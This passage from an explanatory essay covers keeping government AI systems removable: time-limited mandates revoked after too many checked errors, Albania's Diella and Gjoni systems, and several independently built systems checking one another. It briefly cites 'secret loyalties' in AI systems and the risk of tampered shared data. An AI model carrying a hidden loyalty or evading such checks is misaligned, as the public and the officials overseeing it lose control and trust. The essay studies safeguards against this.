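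A time-limited mandate keeps removal possible without requiring anyone to judge each decision. If the AI loses its mandate after more than ten errors in fifty checked decisions, a system with competence 0.95 will almost never lose it, and one with competence 0.6 will keep it about twice in a thousand reviews. But the record applies only to the version that was tested, and developers replace AI systems often. Diella's public service was already on version 4.0 by November 2026, according to *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. The state must also be able to end the mandate in practice, which may be very hard if it has dismissed the officials who used to do the work. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reports a target of using AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, in half of government sectors and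 operations within two years.

Several systems can also check one another. Rama has announced a second system, Gjoni, and expects the two together to have much greater control over procurement. Three systems with competence 0.95 would reach 0.993 by majority vote if they erred independently, but only 0.960 if four fifths of each system's errors came from a shared blind spot. People can also suspend one system and keep the others running, which is an advantage whatever the systems' accuracy. Different organisations would have to build and control the systems to guard against the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe. Two systems that rely on the same agency for their data would both be exposed if someone there tampered with it.
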